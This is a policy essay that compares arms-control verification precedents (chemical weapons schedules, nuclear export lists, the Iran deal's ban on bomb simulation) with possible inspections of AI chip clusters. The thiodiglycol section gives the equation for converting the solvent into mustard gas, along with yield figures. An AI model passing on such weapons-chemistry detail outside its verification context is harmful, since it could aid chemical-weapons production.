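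One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't go out of date. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the Convention's lists, but it was still a chemical weapon because nobody had a permitted purpose for it. States added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. Under the American chip rules, by contrast, a chip just below a threshold isn't covered until officials rewrite the rule.

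The disadvantage is that an inspector can't see a purpose. She can check the "types and quantities" of chemicals, and the Convention's lists, called schedules, help her decide where to focus. The schedules roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no use outside warfare, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

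### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

Thiodiglycol, a solvent in inks and textile dyes, is on Schedule 2, between these extremes. It turns into mustard gas in one step when somebody adds hydrochloric acid:

S(CH2CH2OH)2 + 2 HCl → S(CH2CH2Cl)2 + 2 H2O

The mustard molecule is about 1.3 times as heavy as the thiodiglycol molecule, so a tonne of the solvent yields up to 1.3 tonnes of mustard. Finding thiodiglycol in a dye works tells an inspector little. She has to compare how much the factory bought with how much it used. If the works bought 50 tonnes in a year and its output of cloth accounts for only 5, the manager has to explain the other 45. (These figures are invented.)

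The Convention applies this scrutiny only above certain amounts. A site must declare its thiodiglycol once it makes, processes or uses more than a tonne a year. According to the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that produces more than 10 tonnes a year of chemicals in this class receives an initial inspection within a year of its first declaration, and may receive more later. A tonne, which a site need not declare, could make enough mustard for about 250 American artillery shells of the old 155-millimetre type. Negotiators presumably thought that states wanting to fight a war with mustard would need far more, as Iraq did. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s.

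Chlorine is a harder case. Waterworks use it to kill germs and factories use it to make plastics, but the German army also released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. The Convention does not list chlorine on any schedule, and its rules for unlisted organic chemicals do not apply because chlorine contains no carbon. A plant therefore does not have to declare the chlorine it makes, even though chlorine becomes a chemical weapon under the Convention as soon as someone intends to use it to gas people.

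Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. A routine inspection beforehand could hardly have helped, because chlorine in a Syrian warehouse is ordinary. The investigators relied on samples, damaged cylinders and witnesses. A chlorine attack leaves evidence at the scene, but when somebody uses an AI model to break into a bank, the victims may never find out which chips it ran on.

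### Factories that could make almost anything

The part of the Convention closest to the problem of chips covers large plants that make unlisted chemicals. The UK government says these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". Equipment that makes a harmless additive today might make a weapon ingredient after some changes.

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, requires states to declare every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a plant making one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard contains sulphur, so a plant that handles these elements is a step closer to weapons chemistry, even if its owner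 has done nothing suspicious.

An AI agreement could copy this structure. States would declare large clusters because of what the clusters could do, and the size threshold would be lower for those closest to forbidden work. Fast links between chips, which large training runs need, might trigger the lower threshold, as phosphorus does for chemical plants. This would be an imperfect test, because chips with slow links can still help with reinforcement learning.

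The Convention also allows surprise inspections. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a member state can request a challenge inspection of any site under another's control, declared or not. On paper this closes the gap that Iraq exploited in the nuclear system, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't invoke such inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and propose a new AI inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. Anomalies in computing would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is attractive, but to avoid too many false alarms, inspections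 would have to be triggered only when many chips departed from their declared work together.

They also argue that dual use is "structurally harder" for AI, because sarin has no civilian use whereas a GPU cluster trains both medical models and cyberweapons. That is true of sarin, but thiodiglycol and chlorine are the better comparison. Both have civilian and weapons uses, and inspectors already have to deal with them.

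### The Nuclear Suppliers Group: two lists for exporters

Exporters have to consider how an item will be used before anyone has used it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and keeps two lists of controlled items.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two export-control lists. The first covers nuclear material, and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and the rotors of uranium centrifuges. It is called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards. The second list covers dual-use goods, including high-strength steel, carbon fibre and certain vacuum pumps. The group added it in 1992, after discoveries in Iraq showed how much of a weapons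 programme a state could build from ordinary industrial purchases. A supplier must ask what the buyer wants these goods for, and refuse the sale if there is an unacceptable risk that they will go to a weapons programme.

The dual-use list identifies goods by specification, much as the American chip rules do. A frequency changer, which controls the speed of an electric motor, is on the list if it meets several conditions, including being able to run at 600 hertz or more. Such a device can drive a centrifuge or a high-speed machine tool. The specification excludes most frequency changers, but it can't distinguish those meant for centrifuges from those meant for machine tools.

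The quantity ordered can sometimes indicate the intended use. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. Hospitals use these fast electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The paperwork named a hospital in Soweto, but a hospital needs only a handful. American agents followed the shipment to Pakistan, and Karni pleaded guilty. The officials applied the "types and quantities" test from the Chemical Weapons Convention, although that treaty does not cover spark gaps.

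A specification can also mislead people trying to work out what a buyer intends. Around 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. They exceeded the dual-use list's limits for both strength and diameter, and the CIA judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, and the IAEA reported before the war that centrifuges were an unlikely explanation. After the invasion, American investigators in Iraq concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Because Iraq was under sanctions, the tubes were enough to justify stopping the sale, but they didn't show what Iraq was building.

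An AI chip doesn't fit either list neatly. Nvidia designs the H100 especially for AI, which makes it resemble a trigger-list item, but not especially for forbidden AI, whereas a centrifuge rotor has essentially one use. The dual-use list is therefore the closer model, but it relies on the seller to judge the buyer's stated use before the sale, usually with no way to check it afterwards. Dual-use items also stay where they are after the sale, whereas a buyer can rent out AI chips to customers on another continent.

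### Section T: a ban on a computation

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers banned a kind of computing. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and agreed not to develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Section T of the deal's first annex lists this among activities that could help somebody design a bomb.

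The same section covered some physical equipment, including very fast cameras for filming explosions and systems that set off explosives at many points at once. Iran could have these for non-nuclear work if they were open to monitoring and approved by the Joint Commission, through which the parties oversaw the deal. The ban on simulation had no such exception, presumably because no peaceful programme needs to simulate a nuclear bomb.

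Even so, it can be hard to separate forbidden modelling from permitted modelling. In December 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. It added that some of this modelling, which describes how materials flow under extreme pressure, also applies to conventional explosives. Its evidence included documents and intelligence from member states, but no one had detected the calculations as they ran.

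Checking future compliance was harder still. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that the agency's tools for Section T were limited. He said that Iran had promised declarations or access for inspectors in other parts of the deal, but that he saw no such promise in this section. Russia held that checking Section T was not the agency's job, other parties disagreed, and Amano asked the Joint Commission to clarify. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that a deal without inspections was an empty promise.

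The Joint Commission never publicly settled how to verify Section T. In November 2017 the IAEA reported that it was verifying Iran's commitments under several sections, including Section T, but did not explain how it would check a computer. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran stopped applying the deal's extra transparency measures in February 2021. The United Nations restored its sanctions in September 2025, and the argument over verification ended along with the deal in October, when Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer bound it.

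Section T is the only one of these precedents that restricts a computation. Its failure is too gloomy a forecast for AI in one respect, because a training run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips for months, while a bomb simulation can run almost anywhere. American designers developed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s on computers far slower than a modern phone. But the negotiators' mistake is easy to repeat. They banned a computation without requiring Iran to declare its computers, keep records or admit inspectors to them. An inspector could have checked the fast cameras by visiting a laboratory, finding one and asking to see the approval for it.

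### Why some technologies are harder to control

In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They start from a conflict that every arms agreement faces. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn other secrets.

They expect two properties of a technology to determine how severe this conflict is. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether the two uses need different development work, how states deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to a military one. If distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology.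 If it is high, inspectors who look closely will see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses across armies or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites. States agreed limits with few obstacles from the technology. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States agreed many limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
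| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed limits but needed intrusive inspections or a narrow ban. | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart because they compare programmes rather than materials. A detector can identify plutonium through the wall of a can, but a reprocessing plant looks much the same whether its owner wants fuel or bombs. They argue that states accepted IAEA inspectors in such plants because nuclear work is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or factories.

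### The evidence

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They counted some more than once because those technologies changed over time, which gives 29 cases. The changes provide the best evidence because the same two rivals were negotiating before and after each one.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States wanted extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become bigger and flew from well-known launch centres, while armies had put their missiles in underground silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries signed an agreement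 limiting long-range missiles.

The peaceful and military uses of satellites became harder to tell apart over time. The first satellites had few uses and fairly obvious purposes, and in 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspection clause. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to show that it wasn't a weapon. Those talks failed, as did later ones. The Reagan administration reported in 1984 that inspections might solve the problem of detecting violations but could reveal unacceptably sensitive information.

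Bad relations could also explain why the talks stalled. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed a new missile agreement in June 1979. The missile agreement is their strongest argument, since hostility should have hurt both sets of talks.

The statistical evidence is weaker. Only two of the 29 cases fall in the easiest category, and both are rockets or satellites. Five fall in the hardest: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later satellites. One of those five has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because of major verification problems. States had little reason to negotiate about some of the others, and five cases are too few to show much by themselves.

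### Where AI falls, and the objections

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone," their worst category for arms control. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its use hidden in the code. Inspectors would need to look inside the system, and states would refuse because their armies and companies use the same software. They predict that controls will face insurmountable challenges even when uncertainty about AI declines.

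The prediction for chips rests on less evidence than it appears to. The study excludes technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so its data don't cover AI chips or include any case resembling a treaty on them. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, with no agreements to limit them. They left these out partly because states had little reason to seek limits on parts, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

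"AI" is also too broad a category for an arms-control agreement. Nobody proposes to verify every military program that uses a neural network. A limit on training runs above 10^26 operations would concern only a few very large buildings, and most of the economy would never be inspected. Vaynman and Volpe's own findings support this kind of narrowing. In 1925 states couldn't verify what chemical factories made, so they banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe.

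Distinguishability can also change, as the rockets show. Engineers might increase it by building activity logs into chips, or states might agree to keep large training runs in separate buildings. But developers are currently making training harder to distinguish, because reinforcement learning mixes it with the work of running a chatbot, so a distinction that would be useful in a treaty may not last.

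The objection is weakest on integration. The Chemical Weapons Convention exists even though military and civilian chemicals are hard to tell apart and chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that chemical weapons had only a minor role in armies, so inspections of chemical plants threatened trade secrets more than military secrets. Companies could protect their trade secrets by negotiating limits on access. AI is becoming part of intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and some of that work may run in the same commercial data centres that inspectors would need to visit. Slow power meters and chip counts reveal far less than access to code, but an army might object even to those.

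Vaynman and Volpe's alternative, much like Huang's, is for states to agree on behaviour instead of capabilities, so that nobody has to inspect code. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for many misuses, but it is a poor rule for a model that helps make a pandemic virus, or for weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### The best fit for chips

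The precedents ask different things of an inspector:

| Precedent | What somebody has to establish | Could an inspector do this for chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | The grade of the product | No. A model has no measurable grade, and its file may be elsewhere. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Whether types and quantities fit the declared purpose | Partly. Large mismatches would show. |
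| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Whether the buyer's account is credible | Yes, at the sale, but it says nothing about later use. |
| Section T | Whether somebody ran a forbidden program | Only with sensors or logs already in place. |

The chemical weapons rules are the best fit for things that are dangerous only in some uses, particularly the rules for large plants making unlisted chemicals. Regulators start with a plant's capacity, assume that most owners are innocent, and check whether the plant makes sense for the work its owner describes.

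For chips, an owner might declare that a hall exists to run a chatbot that writes 2 million tokens a second at its busiest. At the speed LMSYS reported, 22,300 tokens a second for each server, that takes about 90 servers, plus another 90 to read the questions, or 1,440 chips. Spare capacity might triple the figure. If the hall contains 37,000 chips, an inspector who hasn't read any conversations still has good reason to ask what the rest are for.

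The test is much weaker against a company with 500,000 chips in legitimate use, which could divert 37,000 without making the total implausible. An inspector can compare the thiodiglycol entering a factory with the products leaving it, because the factory uses up the chemical. Chips are still there after a forbidden run, so an inspector would have to track their hours of use instead. Those 37,000 chips provide about 80 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 operations would use nearly all of them. The owner would have to account for the hours job by job, with a log or a sensor as confirmation.

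This kind of inspection needs people who can judge whether a workload plausibly requires the chips it uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years and already loses expertise as a result. Inspectors would also have to revise their methods often because AI changes within months, whereas the chemical rules of 1997 still largely work.

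An older approach avoids judging purposes altogether. Mayhew and colleagues recall the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which a group of American consultants warned that inspecting otherwise uncontrolled national programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard". The consultants proposed giving the dangerous activities, such as uranium enrichment, to an international authority. Any country that then did such work on its own would be in violation, whatever its purpose. Wasil and colleagues mention an AI version, in which a joint international project would do certain advanced development and everyone else would have to stop.

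Such a rule would treat a large training run much like undeclared plutonium. But in 1946 there was hardly any civil nuclear industry to give up, and the Soviet Union still refused the plan that grew out of the report. An AI version would require companies and governments to give up work they are already doing. Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from a chatbot running on the same chips.
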